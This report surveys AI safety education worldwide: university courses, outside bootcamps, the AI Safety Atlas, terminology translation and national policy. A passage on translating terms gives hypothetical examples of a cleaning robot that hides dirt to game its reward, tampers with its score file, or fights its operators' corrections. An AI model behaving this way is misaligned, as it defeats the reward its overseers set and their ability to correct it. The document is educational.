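The Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá teaches subjects related to AI safety in law and economics. Its *Responsabilidad en la Era de la Inteligencia Artificial* describes a two-week, four-credit summer course on who is liable when AI causes harm. The course compares the approaches of the European Union and the United States. *Tópicos en IA y Economía* (Riascos, 2026) has three themes, one of which is the effect of algorithms on justice and opportunity.

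A second summer course, *IA más allá del poder predictivo* (Dulce and Robles, 2026), had ten three-hour sessions planned for July 2026. Each of the first nine combines theory with Python programming. Students learn about fairness, interpretability, privacy and uncertainty, while alignment is one topic in a session on generative AI. Daily exercises count for 50% of the mark, a presentation for 20% and a final paper for 30%. The syllabus doesn't list credits.

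One session covers conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a range for its next prediction. The developer tests the model on n cases that it didn't train on, sorts the errors by size, and takes the kth smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the share of misses that the developer will accept. Call this error q. The range is the prediction plus or minus q, and it contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

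Suppose a city uses a model to estimate household incomes and pays a benefit to households that earn less than 800,000 pesos a month. With 99 test cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 200,000 pesos and the model estimates an income of 900,000, the range is 700,000 to 1,100,000. The household might qualify, so an official should check.

The guarantee holds only on average across all households. If 80% of households are urban and the range is right for 95% of those, it can be right for only 70% of rural households and still be right for 90% overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90). A method for measuring uncertainty can therefore be unfair, which is a good reason to teach uncertainty and fairness together.

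In Brazil, Saavedra's *IA, Machine Learning e Governança* is a four-credit, 48-hour postgraduate law course at Mackenzie, a private university in São Paulo. It appears to date from 2022. Universidade Federal de Santa Catarina's *Tópicos Especiais em Aplicações Tecnológicas I* (2025) is an undergraduate elective on AI and information security, with 36 class-hours of theory and 36 of practice. PUC-Rio's *Projeto de sistemas de IA* is open to postgraduates in any subject and to some undergraduates. Students design an AI system from the first requirements to monitoring in use, with attention to robustness, fairness, privacy and accountability.

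The other evidence from Brazil is more limited. Insper's *Textos de alunos avaliam os riscos das tecnologias de inteligência artificial* reports that students at Insper, a business and engineering school in São Paulo, devised a model for regulating AI and submitted articles to newspapers. The credits are unconfirmed. The University of São Paulo (USP) has a chair in responsible AI, but no course from it has been found. The catalogues of PUCRS in Porto Alegre and of universities in Chile and Mexico have not been searched.

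Compulsory courses cover a broader range of topics. Fifth-year computing students at Argentina's Universidad Nacional de La Plata take *Aspectos Éticos, Sociales y Profesionales Avanzados de Informática* (2026). One of its four modules covers AI and data analysis, which leaves little time for AI safety. The others cover energy efficiency, security and privacy, and professional ethics.

The words next to *seguridad* show that it means computer security in La Plata's third module and safety at work in its fourth. Abriola avoids the ambiguity by using the English word "Safety" in a Spanish title. The Santa Catarina course does focus on security, but it uses *segurança* in the phrase "information security". None of these titles has *seguridad* or *segurança* unmodified next to "AI", so they don't help to test the linguistic explanation for the Chinese courses.

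### Diplomas and seminars

Argentina also has teaching that may not count towards a degree. In *El futuro de la IA*, Pérez (2025) planned a 16-hour online postgraduate seminar at UBA's philosophy faculty on general AI, superintelligence, human enhancement and machine consciousness. Students submit a final paper and need a mark of at least 4 to pass. In *Inteligencia Artificial y Política*, Pedace (2025) offered another 16-hour seminar in the same programme, on subjects such as how algorithms deepen inequality.

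The Universidad de Buenos Aires offers *Inteligencia Artificial y Sociedad* (2026), a diploma for teachers, researchers and policy staff from across Latin America. The *Diplomatura en Inteligencia Artificial Responsable* at UAI, a private Argentine university, teaches the basics of AI, its ethical risks and how to write prompts. UAI offers it through its extension programme, so the certificate probably carries no degree credit.

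### A course outside the university, step by step

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), a volunteer group founded in 2024, offers the best-documented alternative. BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes this alternative as an unofficial course based on the online alignment course from BlueDot, a training organisation.

1. **Selection.** BAISH looks for people who are interested in AI's vulnerabilities or existential risks and want to explore work in the field. It doesn't ask for a degree or programming experience.
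2. **Language.** Participants need good English.
3. **Preparation.** They spend two to three hours a week on BlueDot's readings and videos.
4. **Classes.** They meet in person on Fridays from 2:30 to 5 p.m. for 13 weeks. Nine sessions are discussions.
5. **Project.** The other four sessions are for a small individual project with a mentor.
6. **Certificate.** Participants must attend seven of the nine discussions and finish the project.

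The classes total 32.5 hours, about half the length of Abriola's course. The certificate shows that someone attended and finished a project, but BAISH doesn't list a minimum standard for it.

UBA's resolution on Abriola's course suggests what BAISH's course lacks. The computer science department proposed Abriola's course, the doctoral committee reviewed it, and the council approved a named lecturer, a syllabus, the hours, a fee and a maximum number of points. To give credit for BAISH's course, UBA would at least have to find a sponsoring department, put a lecturer in charge and have the syllabus approved. It would also need a way to mark the project, and probably more class hours to award three points.

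UBA's five-year approval holds only if the syllabus, hours and fee stay the same. Keeping the syllabus the same could be difficult because BlueDot can change its materials at any time.

### Bootcamps, online groups and visiting lecturers

ML4Good, which started as an EffiSciences project in France, invited applications for a ten-day bootcamp in Brazil in July 2024 with a local partner, Condor Initiative. Participants with some coding experience would build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch, run RLHF and try interpretability methods. They would also discuss governance and spend two and a half days on a project. Tuition, food and accommodation were free. ML4Good announced a bootcamp in the same format with AI Safety Colombia, to be held in Colombia in April 2025.

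CeSIA lists two completed bootcamps in the region, one described as the first in South America and the other as the first in Latin America. These are presumably the bootcamps in Brazil and Colombia, although Brazil is in both regions. CeSIA also lists an eight-week programme by AI Safety Latam, with an optional four-week project, based on CeSIA's textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. Courses that use the textbook commonly require 80% attendance, active participation and a final project for a certificate.

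Not all courses require English. ENAIS, a European AI safety network, advertised an online course in Spanish for February and March 2026, with one facilitator in Mexico and one in Spain. It was open to Spanish speakers of any level.

Universities also bring in outside lecturers. Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Una escuela de invierno referente en Computación* (2026) announces a one-week winter school in July with nine courses, each with three hours of class a day. The lecturers come from industry and from universities such as Oxford and Groningen. They teach for free, and sponsors help keep prices low. None of the courses is about AI safety, although one is about building AI agents. The school was founded in 1987 to teach subjects that degrees usually leave out, so it would be an easy place to try a short AI safety course.

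Argentine universities can also supply such lecturers. RedUNCI's *EIVIA 2026 Gacetilla* (2025) lists a workshop on fairness in predictive models given by researchers from San Martín and Córdoba.

### The Panama notice and other regions

The website of the Technological University of Panama carries a notice for a course that could be mistaken for a local one. The *Certificate Course in Responsible Artificial Intelligence* offers 80 hours of teaching over two weeks, although the hours of its ten modules add up to only 72. Its subjects include bias, privacy, causal inference and explaining a model's decisions.

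The notice is probably Indian. The required qualification is "10+2+3", the usual Indian shorthand for ten years of school, two of higher secondary education and a three-year degree. India's government funds short courses for professionals from other developing countries, which might explain how the notice reached Panama. But the notice doesn't list a provider, place, fee or credit, so it is unclear who offers the course and on what terms. The course doesn't count as a Panamanian university course.

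No course is confirmed in Turkey, Israel, the Gulf, Russia, French-speaking Africa or Southeast Asia, because the university catalogues there have not been searched. CeSIA lists a completed eight-week programme by Paperclip Minimizers, a Russian-speaking group that is not a university.

### Should universities rely on outside providers?

Outside providers can start quickly. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a 2026 funding appeal, reports that the group has run 12 courses since 2024, with more than 80 participants in total. But universities are not always slow. UBA opened the file on Abriola's course in 2023 and approved it the following February. For a single elective, the approval delay may therefore matter less than whether anyone has time to teach it.

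A better reason is expertise, since a university without an AI safety researcher would struggle to teach RLHF as practically as ML4Good does. ML4Good also updates its programme between bootcamps, while the newest reading on Abriola's list is from 2023.

Continuity is a problem for outside providers. ML4Good's spring 2026 bootcamps were in Europe, Canada and South Africa, and ML4Good (2026) announced four more for the summer, all in Europe. A student in São Paulo who missed the 2024 bootcamp may have had to wait years for another nearby. University approval doesn't guarantee continuity either. The Universidad de Buenos Aires approved a postgraduate course, *Inteligencia Artificial y Ética* (2019), for five years, and it is unclear whether the course was renewed.

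Depending on donors is another risk. BAISH relies on 16 volunteers and can't use its existing grants for salaries, so its directors have donated their own money to pay part-time staff. It is seeking $27,000 to pay the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff for six months. Even if it gets the money, it will soon have to raise more.

The donors' aims may also differ from a university's. BAISH wants to reduce existential risk by preparing Argentines for jobs at home or abroad. It reports helping at least 5 members into full-time AI safety jobs and 20 into fellowships and training programmes. It lists at least 25 places in those programmes, so some members probably attended more than one. Like EffiSciences' figures, these measure recruitment. A university might also care about students who stay in Argentina and check a bank's lending model, but BAISH's figures would not include them.

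Requiring good English excludes many students, but the Spanish-language course shows that outside providers can avoid this. Outside providers are also less likely than local teachers to know the local problems. Robles and Dulce, for instance, helped write a test of stereotypes in Spanish and use it in their own course.

Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) describes a $77,000 grant for a six-month research programme in which UBA's researchers mentor students and recent graduates. According to BAISH, participants work 20 hours a week and receive $600 a month. Outsiders contribute as guests. For example, Martinez Suñé's *Seminario AISAR* (2025) announces an online talk by Nora Ammann of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

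The programme started with 6 participants and plans to take 15 in its next edition. It still depends on a donor, but the mentors will probably remain at the university if the grant ends. This makes it a less risky model than a visiting bootcamp, at least where a university has researchers who can supervise the work. Elsewhere, a bootcamp or an online group may be the only teaching available, and a local lecturer who attends one could later propose a course.

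## English, translated and locally written materials

BAISH's students in Buenos Aires need good English, whatever language they speak in class, because BlueDot's readings are in English. Courses often use materials that are in a different language from the one spoken in class or that were written in another country.

India's NPTEL course is in English, but its teachers put it together in India. ENAIS planned a Spanish-language course for early 2026 on capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, which are also the topics of the first four chapters of the AI Safety Atlas, CeSIA's English-language textbook. ENAIS uses the Atlas in its other courses, so participants probably discussed an English text in Spanish.

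Companies sometimes translate their own courses. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI for Developers*, a five-hour online course on privacy and safety, has a Spanish version. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026) is a Chinese textbook for a two-credit introduction to AI, not specifically about safety. It is harder to classify as translated or locally written because Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic, wrote the 14 chapters on 2 September 2026, and the lecturer, Zhu Yanmin, checked them.

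| Course | Language of the class | Language of the readings | Origin of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTEL | English | English | India |
| ENAIS, Spanish group | Spanish | Probably English | Probably France |
| Google Cloud, Spanish version | Spanish | Spanish | An American company |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Chinese | Chinese | An American AI model, with checks in Shanghai |

### The AI Safety Atlas

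The Atlas grew out of teaching materials for the ENS course. Its authors disliked the usual format of AI safety courses, a list of links to papers and blog posts. In their first funding application, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, they complained that the linked texts usually assumed knowledge that students had to look up elsewhere. Markov Grey, the main author, had been in five groups that followed AGI Safety Fundamentals. He found that about half the participants had usually left by the fourth week.

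Bootcamp participants in France and Germany read drafts of the textbook in 2023. Its authors worked for seven or eight months without funding. A grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder, and a smaller one through Manifund then paid for six months of work. When CeSIA introduced itself, it described the textbook as an improved version of the course.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) covers the subject in nine chapters. The first four match the Spanish course. The other five are more technical and cover evaluations (tests of what a system can do and how it tends to behave), reward hacking and RLHF, goal misgeneralisation, scalable oversight, and interpretability.

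The original outline also had a chapter on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means to pursue a goal. That chapter isn't among the nine, and the authors later offered to write it only if they received the largest of four possible budgets.

Many of the Atlas's users are in programmes linked to its authors. CeSIA counts about 150 university students a year and at least 550 people in other programmes. Of these, around 100 are at ENS, where Segerie teaches, and 250 attend ML4Good bootcamps, which CeSIA's founders started. These two groups make up about half of the total, which weakens CeSIA's claim that organisers chose the book on its merits. CeSIA also advertises 7,300 independent readers a year, a figure projected from web statistics.

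The remaining university students are at UBC in Vancouver, and CeSIA describes at least one programme there as a seven-week reading group. Groups in India, Hungary, Norway and Sweden have also used the book. *AI safety solutions risk mapping*, a project on the OECD's AI website that matches risks with tools for reducing them, has used it too.

Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a funding proposal, gives priority to translating the Atlas into Mandarin and reports that volunteers were available for French, German and Portuguese. Only the two largest budgets, €134,000 and €183,000 for a year, include a professional Chinese translation. The summary of the largest budget includes five translations, but the detailed list has only three. It is unclear how much money the proposal raised, and no translation has been found. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry updated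 in July 2026, gives English as the only language.

### Translations of other courses and books

BlueDot reaches many more people than the Atlas. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports having trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, a figure that is also self-reported. One search in Spanish and one in Chinese found no translation of the course. No searches were made for Portuguese, French, Japanese or Hindi versions.

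In 2025, Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course* combined a governance track from BlueDot with an alignment track from the Atlas. It offered both in "English + additional language support", which could mean anything from a glossary to a bilingual facilitator.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has a textbook, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which is free to read online and also available in print and as an audiobook. The University of Freiburg's course has the same title, so it may well use the book. The book's open-access listing gives its language as English, and two searches found no Chinese edition. Translators will also have to choose between the book and the free Coursera course based on it, which is shorter but more up to date.

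Trade books are more likely to be translated because publishers can sell them. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, had a Chinese edition by 2021, when two senior figures in Chinese AI endorsed it. Editions in the other languages are unconfirmed, as are translations of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Both books first appeared before ChatGPT, so a lecturer using a faithful translation of either original edition would have to add material on several years of later developments.

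### Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing. According to its *AI Safety in China #1*, Concordia AI advises on AI safety and governance, supports people who work on safety in China, and takes no money from governments or political groups.

In about 2022, Concordia organised what one of its analysts called the first lecture series on alignment in China. The speakers included Christian, the physicist Max Tegmark and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF. To publicise the series, Concordia translated some English works on alignment into Chinese. It is unclear which works it translated or whether anyone has updated the translations.

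Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, explains Chinese developments to readers of English. In July, it announced the 2026 edition of a report on AI safety in China, along with an interactive website. A lecturer in Paris or Delhi could use these sources to add Chinese research to a reading list. They are less useful to a student in Xi'an who wants an introduction to alignment in Chinese, though Concordia's own website may have more for that student.

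### Three terms in Chinese and Spanish

The English terminology of AI safety is itself a problem for translators. The Atlas criticizes it because students come across "specification gaming", "reward misspecification", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming" for overlapping ideas. A translator has to decide whether these terms need four equivalents or fewer.

The table gives one possible translation of three common terms.

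| English | Chinese | Literal meaning | Spanish | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 对齐 (*duiqi*) | Lining up | *alineamiento* | Lining up |
| Reward hacking | 奖励黑客 (*jiangli heike*) | Reward hacker | *hackeo de recompensas* | Hacking of rewards |
| Corrigibility | 可纠正性 (*ke jiuzheng xing*) | Being correctable | *corregibilidad* | Being correctable |

"Alignment" loses little in its Chinese translation, *duiqi*. Chinese readers know the term from word processors, where it means lining up text with a margin. The image is helpful because students can ask whether the margin for AI is the user's wishes or society's values. Staff at Chinese technology companies also use the word for making sure that colleagues understand each other, which is closer to Shen's idea of alignment in both directions. Some authors instead write 价值对齐 ("value alignment"), which is clearer but leaves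 out alignment with a user's intentions.

"Reward hacking" is harder to translate into Chinese. *Heike* (黑客, "hacker") normally means a person who breaks into computers, so a student who has taken a security course might look for an attacker when the problem is a badly chosen reward. The alternative 奖励作弊 ("reward cheating") avoids this confusion, but it may suggest that the boat in the game CoastRunners knew it was breaking a rule.

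The Spanish *hackeo* has the same problem as *heike*. The more formal *manipulación de la recompensa* could also mean reward tampering, which Grey and colleagues treat as separate from reward hacking. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever its camera sees a clean floor. Pushing the dirt under a carpet is reward hacking in their sense, while changing the file where its points are stored is reward tampering. A rule against hiding dirt wouldn't stop the robot from changing the file, so students need a different word for each.

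"Corrigibility" is arguably better in translation, because few English speakers use "corrigible" in conversation, while Spanish children know *corregir* from their homework and *jiuzheng* is an ordinary Chinese verb. But both translations convey only that something can be corrected, as an exam paper can. The technical term also requires that the system doesn't resist correction, so a robot that fights its operators and loses is correctable but not corrigible.

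A translator can solve most of these problems by defining each term once and giving the English term in brackets. The English terms also help students who later search for research papers.

### Should students have materials in their own language?

The argument for local-language materials has three premises:

1. Students learn better in their own language.
2. Translators can produce accurate versions of the materials.
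3. Someone can keep these versions up to date.
4. Therefore, universities should teach AI safety with materials in their students' own language.

*Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a forum post, argues for a Mandarin version of AGI Safety Fundamentals on the grounds that China has a strong AI industry and most of its people don't speak English. Its author admits to having spent very little time researching the subject. The claim about English is plausible, but its importance for a university course depends on the students who might take it. Graduate students in machine learning already read papers in English and will need to continue, so a course entirely in Chinese could leave them less prepared for research. BIMSA aimed its course at such students and taught it in English.

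English readings may be less suitable for first-year students and civil servants. In Grey's experience, participants dropped out mainly because they couldn't keep up with the reading, and the groups he attended were at American and European universities or online. A student who reads English at two thirds of a native speaker's speed would need four and a half hours to do three hours of weekly reading, plus time to look up words. Dropout would probably be higher among such students, although this is a guess that hasn't been tested by comparing classes.

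Students in the same class may not share a first language. Fewer than half of Indians speak Hindi as their first language, so for many students at IIT Madras, in Tamil-speaking Chennai, a Hindi translation of the NPTEL course would replace English with another second or third language. English may be the fairest choice for a national course in India.

The second premise is weaker for terminology than for ordinary prose. French writers on AI still disagree about "safety":

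- ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, uses *sûreté de fonctionnement* for it and includes false answers under this heading.
- The French summary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* uses *sécurité*.
- CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, a newsletter, uses *sûreté* for the same series of reports, although CeSIA has *Sécurité* in its own name.

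The pair "safety and security" causes more confusion. It becomes *sécurité et sûreté* in METR's *Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté*, a sample policy for AI developers, but *sûreté et sécurité* in Enssib's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a French library school's entry for an EU document. If both kept the English order, *sécurité* means "safety" in the first and "security" in the second, and *sûreté* means the reverse. A student who reads both could easily mistake a rule about hackers for one about accidents.

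Chinese translators face the opposite difficulty, because one Chinese word can mean both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* uses "safety/security" in English, but officials sometimes have to choose one. According to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*, the official English translation of a major party decision used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The Chinese title of Google Cloud's course on AI security uses 安全性, so readers have to learn from the description that the course is about threats and attacks.

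Machine translation reduces the work but doesn't settle which terms to use. A large language model translated the METR policy into French, and METR warns readers that the translation may contain errors. The Atlas expressed similar doubts in 2025, saying that AI tools were good enough for basic translations but not always for high-quality ones. Models have improved since then. If a model can write a Chinese textbook in a day, most of the remaining work is checking it. The Atlas has more than 600 pages, so a lecturer who checks ten pages an hour would need at least 60 hours, which a university could provide more easily than a volunteer could.

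Professional translation would not be very expensive. The €134,000 budget for the Atlas included €32,400 for all outside contractors, some of whom would have run courses or written software, so the Chinese translation would have cost less than €54 a page.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because the English originals change quickly. Ngo's version of the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* is now marked obsolete. A new version replaced it for the course that began in February 2023, so a translation of the old one finished in late 2022 would have been useful for only a few months.

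The Atlas lists falling out of date as a big risk even for the English text. It estimates that improving a section properly takes at least 20 hours. At that rate, revising all nine chapters, which have three to five sections each, would take at least 540 to 900 hours, and translators would then have to redo whatever had changed. In 2025 the project had one full-time employee.

Regular translation is possible when somebody pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and its interim edition both have French summaries. But a summary is much shorter than a textbook, and this report has government backing.

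A cheaper solution is to separate lasting material from material that soon goes out of date. Shanghai Jiao Tong University does this with *Hello, AI*, a book that explains principles, which should last for several years, and a web page called 此刻 ("This moment") that covers current models and products. An AI safety course could do the same, translating the formula for training a reward model once and having a lecturer summarise the latest incident in class.

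The argument is therefore good for introductory courses, where the content is fairly stable and the students' English may be poor. It is much weaker for graduate seminars on recent research, where translated papers would be out of date by the following year. A short glossary and discussion in the local language would probably help more in those seminars.

An accurate, current translation can still have the wrong examples. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) gives the case of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use as an insult for Asians who they think have adopted Western culture. A class that tests a chatbot with a translated list of American insults would miss it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) similarly says that people testing models for dangerous knowledge have to consider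 local institutions and threats as well as the language.

Local authors are more likely to know such things, but they may read too narrowly. In the Chinese e-book on AI security from QQ阅读, 11 of the first 12 references are in Chinese, and the other is an article in English about AI in China. A lecturer could get the advantages of both translated and local materials by translating the chapters on alignment and writing the exercises locally.

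## How national policy reaches university courses

A Chinese lecturer who wants to assign a translated textbook on AI safety may need to get it approved first. Sun Yat-sen University (中山大学, 2026) records an ideological review and a subject review for each textbook that its cybersecurity school plans to use in autumn 2026. The university classes a translated American introduction to statistics as foreign, even though a Chinese publisher prints it, and the book passed both reviews. Reviewers might examine a book with chapters on AI governance more closely.

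Textbook review shapes a course that somebody has already decided to teach. Policy can also help to create a course, and it has four main ways of doing so:

- **Degree approval.** The state recognises a subject as a degree, and universities then have to fill the curriculum.
- **Legal duties.** A law requires certain people to have training, or it creates rules that graduates will need to understand.
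- **State-backed institutes.** A national AI safety institute involves universities in its work, which may then reach their students.
- **Public money.** The state pays for a course or for the project that produces it.

### Degree approval in China

In China, a new undergraduate major must be listed in the Ministry of Education's catalogue. The ministry added AI in its 2018 round of approvals and allowed 35 universities to teach it. By 2026, more than 600 offered AI degrees, according to Zou's *Universities cater to AI study demand* (2026).

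There is less new teaching than the increase suggests. MyCOS, an education research institute that Zou cites, notes that universities often build their AI schools by merging existing programmes in computer science, big data and automation. Employer demand also contributed to the growth. The catalogue still gives the ministry a lot of influence. If each of the 600 programmes admitted only 50 students a year, a compulsory module on AI safety would reach 30,000 students a year, about two and a half times the enrolment of India's NPTEL course in 2024.

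A new major can be approved fairly quickly when the state wants the subject taught. In 2025 the ministry guided nine leading universities in planning a major in embodied intelligence (AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines), according to China Education Daily's *今年新增本科专业都有哪些新动向* (2026). The ministry added the major to the catalogue in April 2026, and Harbin Institute of Technology expected to enrol its first 50 to 60 students that September.

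*38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields* (Zou, 2026) cites the dean in charge at Harbin as saying that the core courses include control systems, intelligent sensing and the integration of AI with physical systems. None is a safety course by name, although the control systems course may well cover how to stop a robot from hitting someone.

Embodied intelligence was one of 38 majors added that month. None of the 30 named in press reports is devoted to AI safety. China Education Daily names 26, ranging from AI for business to tai chi. Zou names two more, agricultural robotics and a major that combines transport and energy engineering. 中国教育新闻网's *关注7个新增本科专业* (2026) names another two, smart landscaping and the high-tech manufacture of musical instruments.

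The other eight titles are unconfirmed, but at most one of them is likely to have "AI" in it. China Education Daily found *zhineng* (智能, "intelligence"), which is part of the Chinese term for AI, seven times in the 38 titles, and six of these are in titles that the newspaper names.

Of the 883 majors now in the catalogue, 845 are older ones. No AI safety degree has been found among the older majors, but the evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues, who proposed new disciplines at Central South University and so had good reason to look for an undergraduate major in "Intelligent Security and Safety", reported that there was none. Universities can still teach the subject within an approved major. Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, for example, makes AI security a speciality of its information security degree.

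China might control a future AI safety major more tightly than most majors. In the ministry's 2025 catalogue of majors, a T in a major's code means that it serves a special economic or social need, and a K means that the state controls which universities may offer it, for instance because it concerns national security. Of the 38 new majors, 20 carry both letters. China's leaders classed AI risks under public security at a meeting in February 2025, so an AI safety major could easily get a K as well.

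Cybersecurity has much stronger institutional support. Global Times' *China’s first university focused on cybersecurity to start enrollment in autumn 2026* (2026) describes a university in Wuhan devoted entirely to cybersecurity. If the university teaches AI *anquan*, it will probably teach it as security.

### The "AI + Education" action plan

In April 2026 China's education ministry and four other government departments issued *“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (2026), an action plan for AI in education up to 2030. One of its 16 measures is to make AI a foundation course at universities, so that all students learn about it. That measure doesn't mention safety or ethics. Other measures do, but mostly as qualities that software should have.

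| Measure | What it covers | Who would act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI as a foundation course, with textbooks for different disciplines | Universities |
| 10 | National AI models for education, with better value alignment, reasoning, safety and ethics | Developers |
| 13 | Research on AI ethics and on how AI affects education | Researchers |
| 16 | Security standards, review of what education models produce, and rules for AI products on campus | Developers and administrators |

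In measure 10, "value alignment" is a goal for engineers rather than a subject for students to study. The plan also calls for an AI model for ideological and political education, so the values are presumably partly the state's.

Measure 16 covers risk in the most detail. It provides for monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and lists problems to prevent, including fraud with AI-generated fakes, academic cheating, excessive exam drilling and leaks of private data. Most of these can happen even when a chatbot does exactly what its user asks. The measure also requires AI applications to be "controllable" but doesn't define the word or mention systems that resist control.

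The ministry's model cases have a similar emphasis. Between April 2024 and October 2025 it published 80 examples of AI in higher education, which are listed in a Hangzhou Normal University newsletter. Judging by their titles, none is about teaching AI safety. The closest ones use AI to teach engineering ethics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cybersecurity at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and national security at the Beijing Institute of Technology.

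The plan does not prevent universities from including safety in the foundation course. Fudan University aims to reach every student with its AI curriculum, according to Zou, and Ningbo University requires each major to offer at least one course that combines AI with another field. Whether these courses cover safety depends on the lecturers.

### The safety framework and the Chinese association

In September 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which does call for AI safety education to develop alongside AI as a discipline. It recommends that schools and research institutes train people in the design, development and governance of safe AI. It also calls for more specialists in particular fields, including self-driving cars, medical AI and brain–computer interfaces.

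The framework is guidance, and it gives universities no deadline or money for this training. An undergraduate major in brain–computer interfaces, introduced in April 2026, is a useful test of the framework's influence. Tianjin University's plan for the major covers devices, chips, algorithms, systems and applications. It doesn't list safety, though students may still encounter it in courses on medical devices.

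According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a researcher at Zhejiang University wrote one of four expert commentaries on the framework. Ji teaches AI security at the same university, but no public record connects the commentary with the course.

National policy also reaches courses through a state-backed institute founded partly by universities that teach AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, began in February 2025 at an event during an international AI summit in Paris. Its founding members include Peking University, Tsinghua University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks. Two Tsinghua professors, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, presented its work there.

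Concordia AI describes the association as a network for expertise and international dialogue and mentions no role in teaching. In early 2025 the association was still waiting for public endorsement from the government, and outsiders didn't know whether it could test AI systems. Its later work is unconfirmed.

The association can't have prompted the alignment course that Peking and Tsinghua share, because Zhu's entry for that course dates from August 2024. The association might still influence later versions, for example if a lecturer used its research in class. The start of this route is documented, but no course has been traced to the association so far.

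### The AI literacy duty in the EU

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. In its original wording, it requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf have enough AI literacy. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and put them on the market or into use under their own name, while deployers use AI systems in their work. How much literacy is enough depends on what people already know, how they use the system and whom it affects.

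Article 4 of the EU AI Act gives universities a reason to train their employees but doesn't require a course for students. A university that uses AI to rank applicants is a deployer, so its admissions officers need to know how the ranking can go wrong. Article 4 also covers a doctoral student who uses an AI tool to mark essays as a paid assistant, but not a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem, because that student isn't acting for the university.

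The duty may now be weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would remove the direct duty on organisations and instead have the Commission and member states encourage providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy. The Omnibus has since become law, but the final wording of Article 4 is unconfirmed. If the proposed wording survived, a university that trains nobody would no longer break Article 4. Neither the original nor the proposed wording requires universities to teach their students.

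The Act's rules for high-risk systems could matter more for training. They cover software that decides on admissions or marks exams. Once the rules apply, the people who oversee such software will need the competence, training and authority to do so. This goes beyond general AI literacy, since an admissions officer who can overrule a ranking of applicants has to recognise when to do it.

The clearest example of the EU AI Act shaping a course is at ETH Zurich, outside the EU. In 2025, students of "Reliable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" there learned how to turn the Act's rules into technical tests. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks developers must guard against where appropriate. A test for Article 15 might measure how many images a classifier still labels correctly after an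 attacker has changed each pixel slightly.

No law required a Swiss university to teach the Act, but the lecturers probably included it because their graduates may build systems for the European market. Research also influenced policy, since researchers were studying adversarial examples about ten years before the term appeared in the Act.

### BrevetAI and public money

BrevetAI is an online AI literacy course from Université Paris-Saclay. Teams at ENS Paris-Saclay developed it as part of a project supported by France 2030, a state investment plan (Université Paris-Saclay, *BrevetAI.fr*, 2026). The university's announcement does not give the amount of support or the state's share of the cost.

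The course explains how AI works, what people use it for, and its ethical, environmental and legal implications. It requires no technical knowledge and combines explanations, expert interviews, practical activities and assessments. Since September 2025, all students and staff at Paris-Saclay have had access to two versions, a Discovery track with two modules (about 10 hours) and an Advanced track with four (about 20 hours).

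Students can earn credits for either track, but the announcement doesn't list how many. At the University of Tübingen's rate of 30 hours of work per credit, the longer track would be worth two thirds of a credit and the shorter one a third. Participants can also earn a micro-credential, a certificate for a small unit of learning.

The university planned to open the course to the whole country from September 2026. Public universities and *grandes écoles*, France's selective higher education institutions, can pay an annual subscription, put the course on their own platforms and award credits for it. Businesses and private institutions can also buy access. Anyone else can take it free on FUN, the French platform for open courses, and pay only for an assessment that leads to a certificate. Public money helped to start the course, but income from this expansion is supposed to fund further development,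 so the course may not need continued public funding.

BrevetAI could help a university or company comply with the original Article 4, because it gives employees an assessed certificate. But Université Paris-Saclay doesn't mention Article 4 in the announcement, so the law may have increased demand for the course without being the reason it was created.

The money has paid for broad teaching. BrevetAI's listed subjects don't include goal misgeneralisation or loss of control. The Turing Seminar at ENS Paris-Saclay covers both, but for a much smaller group of students. Public money has also supported more technical teaching in France, since CentraleSupélec's programme for engineers grew out of the state-funded Confiance.ai.

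### India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil

These four countries have mostly chosen light regulation or are still debating it, and none of the policies below requires a university course on AI safety.

| Country | Main law or guidelines | AI safety institute | University teaching tied to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Voluntary governance guidelines, November 2025 | Announced in January 2025 | None found |
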